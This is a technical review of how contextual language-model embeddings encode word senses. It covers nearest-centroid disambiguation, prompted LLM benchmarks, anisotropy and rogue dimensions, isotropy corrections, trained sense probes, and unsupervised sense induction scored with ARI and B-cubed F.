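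A rough calculation shows why a few examples go so far. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part that all occurrences of the sense share and a part specific to its sentence. If the sentence-specific parts are independent and average out to zero, with a mean squared length of v, then the centroid of n examples misses the shared part by a mean squared distance of

v / n

The error is v with one example and v/3 with three, so going from three to 30 examples can remove only part of the remaining third. The error may shrink more slowly than this because real sentences aren't fully independent, since several may come from the same article or concern the same topic.

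Even with more examples, centroids classify some words less accurately than trained models do. For "bass", the centroids reached 84.5%, while the classifier with static vectors reached 94.2% and the fine-tuned model 95.8%. The senses are the bass guitar, the double bass and the singing voice, which all appear in sentences about music. For "yard", the centroids reached 88.9% and the fine-tuned model 99.5%. Distance to a centroid weights every coordinate equally, including those unrelated to sense, whereas training can pick out the useful ones. Coenen and colleagues trained a projection to do this, which raised their own score from 71.1 to 71.5.

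The distance to the chosen centroid gives some indication of how reliable an answer is. With BERT-large, over 97% of answers with a cosine similarity above 0.75 were correct, while wrong answers had similarities from about 0.5 to 0.9. Since overall accuracy was already 95.8%, a threshold at 0.75 would improve precision only slightly.

### Why the all-words scores are lower

These experiments help to explain the weak all-words results. A change in the type of text seems to matter little when the senses are clear. Loureiro and colleagues tested the Wikipedia centroids for seven of the nouns on sentences from SemCor and the older competitions. Average accuracy with BERT-large was 93.8%, compared with about 95% for the same words on Wikipedia. However, the new test had only 13 to 48 sentences per word, and accuracy for "square" dropped from 96.1% to 73.1%.

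WordNet's fine distinctions account for some of the errors, but merging senses only slightly raises the share of the baseline's errors that the centroids remove. When Loureiro and colleagues merged senses from the same subject area in the five-competition suite, the score for BERT-large centroids rose from 73.5 to 82.8, and the baseline rose from 64.8 to 76.2. The share of errors removed therefore rose from 25% to 28%. For nouns alone, it was 29% after the merger, far below the almost 90% for the twenty Wikipedia nouns.

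The two remaining differences are that the Wikipedia nouns have labelled examples for every sense in the test, and that experts chose senses that are easy to distinguish. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two advantages. Since three examples per sense work nearly as well as hundreds, adding examples for senses that have no usable ones in SemCor would probably help more than adding sentences for common senses.

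The scores show that an occurrence's neighbourhood in BERT's space carries information about its sense. Where labelled examples are plentiful, the classifier beats the frequency baseline by about 20 points on the lexical samples and 29 on the Wikipedia nouns. However, the classifier can succeed without any gap between the senses, as it did with the invented grid of points.

### Prompted language models

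Newer systems often use a different method, in which the user gives a large language model a sentence and a list of definitions for one of its words, and asks which definition fits. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, tested models this way on a corrected version of the older competition data, with 4,917 occurrences. GPT-4o scored 83.2 when the prompt included a few solved examples, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.0. ConSeC, a system trained specifically for disambiguation, scored 83.0, and the most-frequent-sense baseline scored 65.2.

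GPT-4o scored higher than ConSeC on unfamiliar material. On 370 occurrences from 42 subject areas, it scored 76.8 and ConSeC 56.6. It also led by 84.3 to 82.2 on newly labelled news sentences, so it is unlikely that GPT-4o did well on the older test only because the answers were in its training data. On a set of 476 hard cases, GPT-4o scored 45.6 and ConSeC 7.4, but this comparison favours GPT-4o because the set contains only cases that specialised systems had got wrong. Without the hard cases, ConSeC led by 88.5 to 85.0.

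Average scores on a development set varied by about five points across 20 ways of phrasing the question. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions, GPT-4o's score fell only from 82.3 to 81.3, but the smallest Llama model's fell from 56.3 to 40.4. Part of the small model's success evidently came from a tendency to choose definitions near the top of the list. An expert annotator scored 91.25 on a random sample of the test, compared with 82.5 for GPT-4o.

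More recent models score higher. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* and found that the best, GPT-5.5, chose the right sense 95.6% of the time. Claude Fable 5 reached 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant.

Much of the increase comes from corrections to the answer key. The same GPT-5.5 answers score 85.4% with the original labels, 91.8% with the labels in Meconi and colleagues' version, and 95.6% with further corrections by Philippov and colleagues. The baseline for the same items rises much less, from 58.9% to 61.6%. In one corrected item, the original label for "study" was the activity of examining something, although the next sentence showed that it meant the written report.

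The corrections may favour language models. Philippov and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help select 363 suspicious items, which three lexicographers then reviewed without being told which answers came from the old labels and which from a model. They changed 211 labels, and 56 items were dropped. A label could change only where GPT-5.5 gave a different answer, so wrong labels that matched its answer stayed in the key. Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection and gained almost as much from the corrections, which suggests that they don't merely reflect GPT-5.5's tendencies, though the two models could share some errors.

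Some of the remaining disagreement comes from WordNet. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 124 of the 363 suspicious items. When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses using their own grouping, the three best models reached about 98.7%. Scores on the hard items also rose with three groupings made by other people.

### Behaviour and vectors

A prompted score measures behaviour, and it can't be compared directly with the 73.5 for BERT-large centroids. The tests differ, and the newer one leaves out words with only one WordNet sense, which are easy to get right and are included in the older suite. The prompted model also receives more information, because its input contains the definitions as well as the sentence, and its attention layers can compare the two before it answers. It can therefore answer correctly even if the vector for "bank" isn't near the vectors of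 other occurrences with the same sense.

*WiC is Not WSD* (2026) illustrates the difference with many of the nouns from CoarseWSD-20. The prompted models had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. When the prompt listed the possible senses, the larger Llama 3 model was right 97.8% of the time for "bank" but only 72.9% for "club", and the larger DeepSeek model scored 97.8% and 76.0%. "Club" is also difficult for human annotators and for BERT's centroids, so the difficulty is probably due partly to the senses themselves. The models' accuracies aren't comparable with those of the centroids, because deciding between "same" and "different" is a different task from choosing a sense.

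Vectors from a model trained to distinguish senses can also do much better than BERT's centroids. Philippov and colleagues trained one such system, Glite LENS, on SemCor after large language models had replaced many of the original labels. One of its encoders computes a vector for the word in its sentence, another computes a vector for each definition, and the system picks the definition that matches best. It scores 83.6 on the five-competition suite, about ten points more than BERT-large centroids.

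That score shows how much sense information training can put into vectors. The centroid and k-NN scores are better evidence of how a language model arranges senses without such training, because those experiments use labels only to name the neighbours, without changing the vectors.

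## Which distances and dimensions carry the sense

The nearest-neighbour classifiers use only the order of the distances, so they can work even when the distances themselves are hard to interpret. A cosine similarity of 0.9 between two occurrences of "bank" is no evidence of a shared sense if two random words also have a similarity of 0.9. In the upper layers of some models, random words have similarities close to this.

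### Similarity between random words

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2 on words that appeared in at least five different contexts. For every layer, he computed the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions (isotropy), this average would be zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, so the vectors must lie in a narrow cone, which is called anisotropy. BERT and ELMo were also anisotropic, generally more so in higher layers.

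He then measured how similar a word is to itself. For a word w with n occurrences, the self-similarity is the average over all pairs:

SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σ_j Σ_k≠j cos(x_j, x_k)

Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity between random words from each word's self-similarity. A raw self-similarity of 0.95 is high if random words average 0, but if they average 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than random words are. The adjusted value fell towards the upper layers in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. He concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors.

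Low self-similarity isn't a sign that a word has many senses. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, which Ethayarajh attributes to the variety of contexts they appear in.

He also measured the share of the variance in a word's vectors that a single direction can explain:

MEV(w) = σ_1² / Σ_i σ_i²

Here the σ_i are the singular values of the matrix of the word's vectors, which measure how far the vectors extend along successive axes. After adjustment, the average share was below 5% in every layer, and Ethayarajh took this as evidence that the models don't simply give each word one of a few fixed sense vectors. The reported values are hard to reconcile with the formula, though. For vectors of equal length, the formula can't give a share below their average cosine similarity, yet he reports an unadjusted share of about 30% for GPT-2 in layers where even random words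 have an average similarity of 0.6. He may have subtracted each word's average vector first. A low share would then mean that most of the variation around that average comes from something other than a single difference in sense, but a classifier could still tell the senses apart.

### A few dominant coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the anisotropy to a handful of coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each one contributes:

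contribution of coordinate i = u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also removed the largest contributors and measured what proportion of the variance in the original cosine similarities the remaining coordinates explained. The last two columns of the table give this proportion.

| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | Explained without the top one | Explained without the top three |
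|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 coordinates largely determines which pairs of embeddings look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. The values of these dimensions depend strongly on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the input, which has little to do with word sense.

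A few coordinates can also dominate Euclidean distance, though less so in BERT. A coordinate with the same large value in every embedding raises every cosine similarity but cancels out of Euclidean distance. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate with the highest variance, the rest explained over 92% of the variance in Euclidean distance in each of BERT's first nine layers, though only 43% in layer 11. When they removed three coordinates in GPT-2's layer 9, the rest explained almost none of the variance.

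After five coordinates were removed from each layer, the average cosine between random words was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model, and embeddings of the same word in different contexts remained clearly similar in all layers. A few coordinates therefore account for much of what Ethayarajh measured in the upper layers.

### Centring, standardising and removing components

Four invented occurrences of "bank" show how a large coordinate hides a difference in sense. The first of their three coordinates is large and unrelated to sense, and the other two depend only on sense.

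- Money: (12, 1, 0) and (8, 1, 0)
- River: (12, 0, 1) and (8, 0, 1)

The two money vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999. The first money vector and the first river vector have a cosine similarity of 0.993, even though they share only the first coordinate. There are three common ways to correct for this.

Centring subtracts the average vector, here (10, 0.5, 0.5), from each occurrence's vector. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so all coordinates vary equally. The third method centres the vectors and deletes the top few principal components, the axes that PCA finds. Here, the top axis is the first coordinate.

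| Correction | Two money vectors | First money and first river vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Centring | −0.78 | 0.78 |
| Standardising | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Centring and removing the top component | 1 | −1 |

Centring alone makes matters worse here because it removes the first coordinate's large average but not its large variation. Timkey and van Schijndel found something similar in real models when they compared cosine similarities with human ratings of word pairs. Centring improved the match in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary a great deal. Standardising worked best overall. It improved the match in every layer except BERT's early ones, and the last layers then did about as well as the middle ones. Replacing the values in each vector with their ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, also helped in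 every layer. But they averaged each word's vectors over hundreds of sentences, so these tests concern similarity between words, not between the senses of one word.

In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) corrected the embeddings by grouping vectors with k-means, centring each group and removing its top components. To test the correction on senses, they measured the average Euclidean distance between occurrences of the same verb, using verbs from SemCor with at least two senses that each occur ten times or more.

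| Model | Same tense, same sense | Same tense, different sense | Different tense, same sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13.44 | 14.24 | 14.87 |
| BERT, corrected | 10.31 | 10.50 | 10.32 |
| RoBERTa | 5.89 | 6.31 | 6.86 |
| RoBERTa, corrected | 4.78 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| GPT-2 | 48.82 | 48.19 | 50.86 |
| GPT-2, corrected | 9.32 | 9.53 | 9.49 |

Before the correction, in all three models, a change of tense moved a verb's embedding further than a change of sense did. After it, occurrences with the same sense were closer on average, even if their tenses differed. But with tense held constant, a change of sense increased the distance in BERT by 6% before the correction and by less than 2% after it, so the deleted components probably carried some information about sense as well as tense.

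The benefit for a trained classifier was small. On Word-in-Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy with BERT's vectors rose from 60.0% to 61.0%. Correlations between cosine similarity and human ratings of sentence similarity rose much more, for example from 47.4 to 66.0 on one benchmark. This difference is plausible because a trained classifier can learn to ignore unhelpful coordinates, while cosine similarity can't.

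Extreme coordinates are sometimes useful. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*, found that after a model was trained further on a task, a single extreme coordinate could be enough to perform it with few errors. If the large first coordinate in the "bank" example had depended on sense, deleting it would have removed the information the classifier needed.

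### Isotropy within clusters

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that the space is isotropic within clusters, meaning that the vectors in a cluster point in many directions once the cluster's average is subtracted. They identified isolated clusters in the embeddings of models such as BERT, as well as low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. They attributed the narrow cone to the clusters' off-centre positions.

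Rajaee and Pilehvar's results only partly support this. For each direction u, they summed exp(u · x_i) over all vectors, then divided the smallest sum by the largest. The ratio is close to 1 for an isotropic space. For BERT, it was 0.00005 originally, 0.010 after they centred all the vectors together, and 0.262 after they centred 20 clusters separately. RoBERTa reached 0.603, but GPT-2 stayed below 10⁻⁴⁰, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had reported.

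Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the disagreement arose because Cai and colleagues measured isotropy with cosine similarity. After centring, the vectors in a cluster add up to zero, so their positive and negative dot products largely cancel. The average cosine can therefore be near zero even if the cluster is stretched along a line. Their plot of GPT-2's vectors shows this kind of shape.

These studies cluster the vectors of many different words together. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that most of their clusters contained punctuation, and others contained function words. Such clusters are not evidence that the occurrences of a single word, such as "bank", divide by sense.

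In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue that a space can't both be isotropic and contain well-defined clusters. High silhouette scores require points in the same group to be close together, while by their derivation isotropy requires all points to be far apart. When they adjusted word and sentence vectors to suit a linear classifier, silhouette scores rose as isotropy fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

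This argument does not hold in general. Four tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a silhouette score near 1, yet they vary equally along both axes, which is perfect isotropy by the measure that Mickus and Attieh use. The argument works better for a single word with two senses, because the averages of the senses differ along only one axis out of hundreds. Moving them far apart makes the word's vectors vary more along that axis than along others. A correction that makes the vectors of one word more isotropic could therefore weaken its sense clusters.

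### A projection trained on senses

Unlike these corrections, the semantic probe of Coenen and colleagues uses sense labels. It is a linear map trained to bring occurrences of the same sense together. The procedure has four steps.

1. Start with a random matrix B that turns a 768-coordinate vector x from BERT-base into a vector Bx with m coordinates.
2. Compute the average cosine similarity between transformed vectors with the same sense, and the average for vectors with different senses.
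3. Adjust B to reduce the second average minus the first.
4. Ignore any change in either average beyond 0.1 from its value before training.

The last step is called clamping. For example, if same-sense pairs started with an average similarity of 0.6, raising it above 0.7 would bring no further reward. Without clamping, training mostly pushed already well-separated clusters further apart.

Coenen and colleagues trained the probe on SemCor words with at least two senses that each appear more than once, then repeated their centroid classification with the transformed vectors. As a control, they used untrained random matrices of the same size.

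| Coordinates kept (m) | Trained probe, accuracy (%) | Random projection, accuracy (%) | Probe's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

The trained probe keeps almost all of its accuracy down to 128 coordinates, where the random projection is only 1.65 points behind it. Each coordinate of the random projection is a random mixture of all the original ones, and with enough of them, the relative distances between vectors stay roughly the same. Coenen and colleagues suggest that sense information may occupy a lower-dimensional part of the space, but such a small gap is weak evidence for a subspace specific to sense.

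The trained probe's lead over the random projection grows as m shrinks. With 32 coordinates, the random projection scores no better than the most-frequent-sense baseline of 64.8, while the trained probe keeps about half of the full vectors' gain over that baseline. Training evidently found directions with more sense information than average, but the other directions may also carry some. A direct test would be to delete the probe's directions and measure how well senses can be classified from the rest of the vector.

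Coenen and colleagues also compared their sense probe, A, with Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe, B. B is a linear map that makes the squared distance between two words approximate the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. If the two maps used separate directions, the product ABᵀ would be zero. The singular values of ABᵀ and AᵀB fell to zero faster than those of A or B alone. Coenen and colleagues took this to suggest that sense and syntax occupy separate, orthogonal subspaces.

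However, two identical probes could show the same pattern. If A and B were the same matrix, with singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, their product would have singular values of 1, 0.25 and 0.01, which also fall faster. The comparison is therefore compatible with separate subspaces but doesn't establish them.

### Newer decoder models

Most of these measurements date from 2019 to 2021 and concern small models, but Macocco, Graichen and colleagues also found extreme coordinates in the last layers of many modern language models. Their paper, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, traces these coordinates to a tendency to predict frequent words, which the remaining coordinates can counteract when a rarer word fits the context better. The extreme coordinates would therefore make two occurrences of "bank" more similar in the last layer for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of "bank".

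*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) examined GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, and kept only pairs for which the model's next-word predictions differed. In the late layers, the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors rose again, even though the predictions differed most there. Replacing one late-layer vector with the other changed the output accordingly, so the vectors still contained the distinction. The experiment shows that cosine similarity can understate a sense difference, but it can't show how often this happens because of how the pairs were chosen.

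Scott and colleagues compared uncorrected vectors, so a few large coordinates could explain some of the late rise in similarity, but probably not all of it. They cite a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues that corrected for anisotropy and still found that the separation between senses in Llama and Qwen models grew and then shrank in the late layers.

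## Finding senses without labels

Nearest-neighbour classifiers need a list of senses and at least one labelled occurrence of each. Word sense induction groups a word's occurrences by sense without either. Researchers use labels only to check the result.

Finding senses without labels is a stricter test of the geometry, because a clustering algorithm has only the positions of the vectors. It can recover the senses only if there are gaps between them, and only if those gaps are more prominent than the ones caused by topic, grammar or other differences between sentences. The invented grid of adjoining regions has no gaps between senses. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between what a trained classifier can extract from a model's vectors and whether the senses are already separate without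 one.

### Merging neighbours and finding dense groups

Agglomerative clustering starts with every occurrence in its own cluster. It merges the two closest clusters, recalculates the distances and repeats until one cluster is left. A common version, average linkage, defines the distance between two clusters as the average distance between all pairs with one member in each. The user then has to choose which stage's clusters to use.

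Suppose that six occurrences of a word lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 4, 20 and 21. The algorithm first pairs 0 with 1, 3 with 4, and 20 with 21. It then merges the two pairs on the left, at an average distance of 3, and finally adds the pair on the right, at an average distance of 18.5. A program can choose among these stages by calculating the silhouette score at each one and keeping the highest. Here three clusters score 0.75 and two score 0.90, so the program would choose two, even if the three pairs were three different senses.

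The silhouette score compares each point only with the nearest other cluster. Marques and colleagues point out that two clusters close together therefore lower each other's scores, while a distant third cluster scores well. The score is also undefined for a single cluster, so a program that relies on it can never identify a word as having only one sense.

Density-based methods search for crowded areas separated by sparse ones. One such method is HDBSCAN, which Campello, Moulavi and Sander introduced in 2013.

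1. For each point x, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour, called the core distance. It is short in crowded areas and long in sparse ones.
2. Replace the distance between two points with max(core(x), core(y), ‖x − y‖). This moves isolated points further from everything else.
3. Link all points closer together than some limit, then lower the limit step by step, so that the points break up into smaller groups.
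4. Count a break as a real split only if at least two of the parts reach a minimum size. Treat smaller fragments as stray points.
5. Keep the groups that persist over the widest range of limits, and label the leftover points as noise.

The user sets k and the minimum size, and the number of clusters follows from the data. With k = 2, the isolated clusters in the earlier table form two groups of three for any limit between about 1.5 and 9. The even grid never divides in two, because each of its points has at least two neighbours at distance 1. All twelve points stay linked until the limit drops below 1, and then every link disappears at once.

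### Scoring a clustering against labels

The labels of the clusters are arbitrary, so researchers can't simply count correct answers. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of occurrences instead. Let a be the number of pairs with the same sense in the same cluster, b the pairs with the same sense in different clusters, c the pairs with different senses in the same cluster, and d the pairs with different senses in different clusters. Then

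ARI = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d))

A perfect clustering scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.

The B-cubed F score looks at single occurrences. An occurrence's precision is the share of its cluster that has the same sense as it does. Its recall is the share of all occurrences with its sense that are in its cluster. Both counts include the occurrence itself. If P and R are the averages over all occurrences, the score is

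F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose that "bank" occurs ten times, eight in the money sense and two in the river sense. If a program puts everything in one cluster, each money occurrence has a precision of 0.8 and each river occurrence 0.2, so P = (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68. The cluster contains every occurrence of both senses, so R = 1 and F = 0.81. If the program instead puts the river occurrences in their own cluster but splits the money occurrences evenly between two others, P = 1 and R = (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.6, so F = 0.75.

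| Clustering of ten occurrences | Precision | Recall | B-cubed F | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one cluster | 0.68 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 money, 4 money, 2 river | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 7 money, 1 money with 2 river | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The single cluster, which ignores sense, gets a higher B-cubed score than clusters that never mix senses. The ARI reverses this ranking. The last row shows that a program can still beat the single cluster on both measures if it finds the rare sense and leaves the common one nearly whole.

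### Regions without gaps in BERT

Yenicelik and colleagues tested BERT's last-layer vectors with a linear classifier and with clustering algorithms, using SemCor's labels for both. A linear classifier separates two senses with a flat boundary. With 768 coordinates and at most 500 vectors per word, such a boundary exists for almost any division of the vectors, meaningful or not. The researchers therefore used PCA to reduce the vectors to between 10 and 100 coordinates and measured accuracy on occurrences they had kept out of training. They also repeated examples of the rarer sense until both senses were equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

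| PCA axes kept | Share of variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 74% |
| 20 | 44% | 80% |
| 30 | 54% | 82% |
| 50 | 70% | 87% |
| 75 | 79% | 83% |
| 100 | 85% | 89% |

Each sense is therefore the most common one on its own side of a boundary. Adding axes along which the vectors vary less also raises accuracy, apart from one dip, so the ten axes with the most variance don't contain all the information about sense.

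These figures are averages for the two most common senses of three words, "was", "one" and "is", because few words in SemCor have enough labelled examples. "Was" and "is" are forms of the same verb, and none of the three words has unrelated meanings like those of "bank". Yenicelik and colleagues report similar results for other words and for more than two senses. If they repeated the rare examples before setting the test items aside, some test items would also have been in the training data, and the accuracies would be too high.

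For the clustering test, they took hundreds of occurrences of each word from SemCor and a news corpus and reduced the vectors to 20 coordinates. They chose six words for development ("was", "thought", "made", "only", "central" and "pizza") and six for testing ("run", "round", "down", "bank", "key" and "arms"). All five algorithms can determine the number of clusters themselves, but none found distinct clusters with their default settings.

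Yenicelik and colleagues then searched for better settings in 300 trials. A modified version of the Chinese Whispers algorithm did best, with an ARI of 0.457. It links vectors whose cosine similarity is well above average, then spreads cluster labels along the links until groups of linked vectors share a label. Affinity propagation reached 0.316, HDBSCAN 0.298, mean shift 0.251 and DBSCAN, an older density-based method, 0.170. Because the search used the sense labels to find the best settings, these scores overstate how well the algorithms would do without those labels. All of them are still below the 0.7 that Yenicelik and colleagues consider desirable before concluding that clusters and senses overlap significantly.

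They conclude that BERT's vectors form regions for different senses that blend into one another without a clear break. The failure with default settings supports this more directly than the low ARI does. In the "bank" example, clusters that never mix senses score only 0.37 because one sense is split in two. Similarly, the weapons sense of "arms" had its own group, while the body-part sense was spread over three groups that differed in mood. For a word with a single sense, such as "pizza", any split scores 0, which lowers the average if the word is included.

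The default settings may also suit 20-dimensional data badly, and a gap could lie in the dimensions that PCA removed. The experiment tested only the last of twelve layers, and in BERT's upper layers a few large coordinates can dominate similarity. The experiment is good evidence that these words have no gaps in the last layer wide enough for standard algorithms to find easily. It is weaker evidence about other layers or about words in general.

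Yenicelik and colleagues also found that words with many WordNet senses have widely scattered vectors, but that some words with only one sense do too. A program therefore can't infer from the scatter that a word is ambiguous, which is one reason it's hard to choose the number of clusters.

### Natural sense frequencies

Most tests of word sense induction use words that the organisers chose because they are ambiguous. One popular set, from SemEval-2010, has 100 words with an average of 3.79 senses, and another, from SemEval-2013, has 50 words, most of them with exactly 100 sentences. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) argues that such tests leave out part of the task, because many words in ordinary text have only one sense and a program has to discover which ones.

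They therefore built a test from SemCor. For each of nouns, verbs and adjectives, they randomly drew lemmas (dictionary forms) that occur at least twice, until they had about 10,000 occurrences. They divided these into a development set and a test set that share no lemmas. The development set has 15,308 occurrences of 1,271 lemmas, or about 12 per lemma. Its verbs average 2.39 senses, its nouns 1.75 and its adjectives 1.69.

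They scored the results with B-cubed F, averaged over lemmas and weighted by each lemma's number of occurrences. This weighting affects comparisons with other scores. In 2024, Liétard, Denis and Keller reported a B-cubed score of 80% for clusters of BERT vectors on SemCor nouns, but they weighted every noun equally and left out nouns with ten or fewer occurrences.

Mosolova and colleagues chose B-cubed because it was the only measure they compared that reacts to four kinds of change in a clustering. The score falls when a cluster mixes senses and when a sense is spread over several clusters. Adding a stray occurrence to a clean cluster lowers the score more than adding it to a mixed one, and many small errors lower it more than one small error in a large cluster. Measures based on pairs also give too much weight to common senses. In the "bank" example, the river sense makes up a fifth of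 the occurrences but only one of the 29 pairs that share a sense.

### Substitutes, sense vectors and prompts

For the simplest method, Mosolova and colleagues applied agglomerative clustering to BERT's vectors and used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, from two to 15. They also tried X-means, a version of k-means that determines the number of clusters automatically and can return just one. They tested every layer and reported results from the best one.

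They compared this with two earlier systems that don't cluster BERT's vectors. In Amrami and Goldberg's 2019 system, BERT predicts words that could replace each occurrence of a word, perhaps "shore" or "dock" for "bank" in "we moored by the bank". The system turns the predictions for each occurrence into a vector of substitutes, then applies agglomerative clustering to these vectors. It gets better substitutes by adding short patterns such as "bank and …" to the text.

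In 2022, Eyal, Sadde and colleagues scaled up this approach. They induced senses for the roughly 16,000 words that BERT-large represents as single tokens, and used those senses to label all of English Wikipedia.

Substitutes omit any part of BERT's vector that doesn't affect which words it predicts, such as some details of the individual sentence. This means they can form clear groups even if the vectors do not. Finding senses from substitutes would show that BERT's predictions differ by sense, but not that its vectors are separated by sense.

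PolyLM, which Ansell, Bravo-Marquez and Pfahringer introduced in 2021, includes senses in the model from the start. It is a language model that learns a fixed number of sense vectors for each word while it learns to predict missing words. The probability of a word w in a context is the sum over its senses:

P(w | context) = Σ_k P(sense k of w | context)

Training also favours solutions in which one sense of a word is much more probable than the others in a given context. To induce senses, the user assigns each occurrence its most probable sense. PolyLM has separate senses by design, so its scores aren't evidence about how BERT arranges senses.

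Finally, Mosolova and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two Llama models a numbered list of all the sentences containing a given word, and asked them to label each sentence with a sense identifier.

### One cluster per lemma

The simplest baseline puts all the occurrences of a lemma in one cluster. On the development set, it had the highest overall score.

| Method | Verbs | Adjectives | Nouns | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
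| One cluster per lemma | 65.7 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| PolyLM, large version | 68.5 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| BERT-large, agglomerative | 65.8 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| BERT-large, X-means | 63.2 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| Substitutes from BERT-large | 65.2 | 75.5 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 63.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 68.7 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| One cluster per occurrence | 25.5 | 22.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

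Verbs are the exception because they have the most senses, so a single cluster mixes more of them. PolyLM and the larger Llama model beat the baseline on verbs by about three points, but BERT-large's agglomerative clusters beat it by only 0.1 points. Substitutes did no better on verbs than BERT's own vectors.

The low scores of the prompted models partly reflect trouble with the task's format. After about 300 sentences, the Llama models tended to stop, repeat an answer or write irrelevant text. All three models sometimes asked for a list of senses or refused to answer, and Mosolova and colleagues gave all missing answers the same dummy label. They suggest that smaller batches, or asking first for a list of senses, might work better. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and newer models may also do better, since they choose among given definitions much more accurately. Poor answers to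 a prompt also don't show that a model's vectors are poorly separated.

The ranking depends on the measure. PolyLM scores 33.6 on normalised mutual information, which measures how much the clusters reveal about the senses, followed by substitutes at 32.1, GPT-4o at 29.2 and the single cluster at 28.1. The single cluster's score probably comes from lemmas with one sense, because it scores 0 on this measure in the older tests, where the words are ambiguous. Mosolova and colleagues distrust the measure because it doesn't penalise dividing one sense among several pure clusters.

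On the SemEval-2010 words, the single-cluster baseline has a B-cubed score of 64.1, compared with 52.8 for substitutes and 49.2 for PolyLM. Those words average nearly four senses, so the baseline doesn't score well only because of unambiguous words. But on the SemEval-2013 words, PolyLM scores 66.7 and substitutes score 64.1, both above the baseline's 61.2, on a version of B-cubed that allows several senses per occurrence.

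### Extra sentences and Wiktionary

Mosolova and colleagues then added unlabelled sentences before clustering and scored only the original occurrences. Adding up to 150 sentences per lemma from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, raised the score for BERT-large from 71.1 to 73.6, matching the single-cluster baseline. Adding only ten per lemma raised it to 72.6, and adding over 45,000 sentences generated by GPT-4o raised it to 72.4.

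They also used Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, in three ways. They trained BERT-large further on its example sentences, so that vectors for the same Wiktionary sense moved closer together. They added the examples to the data and forced examples with the same sense into the same cluster. Finally, they set the number of clusters to the number of senses that Wiktionary lists.

| Method, on the test set | B-cubed F |
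|---|---|
| BERT-large with all three uses of Wiktionary and extra sentences | 76.0 |
| One cluster per lemma | 74.4 |
| BERT-large with extra sentences only | 74.0 |
| PolyLM, large version | 72.7 |

The method without a dictionary scores 0.4 below the baseline, a difference that may be due to chance, since Mosolova and colleagues tested significance only for differences between embedding models. The method that beats the baseline relies on labels, because Wiktionary's editors have already sorted its examples by sense.

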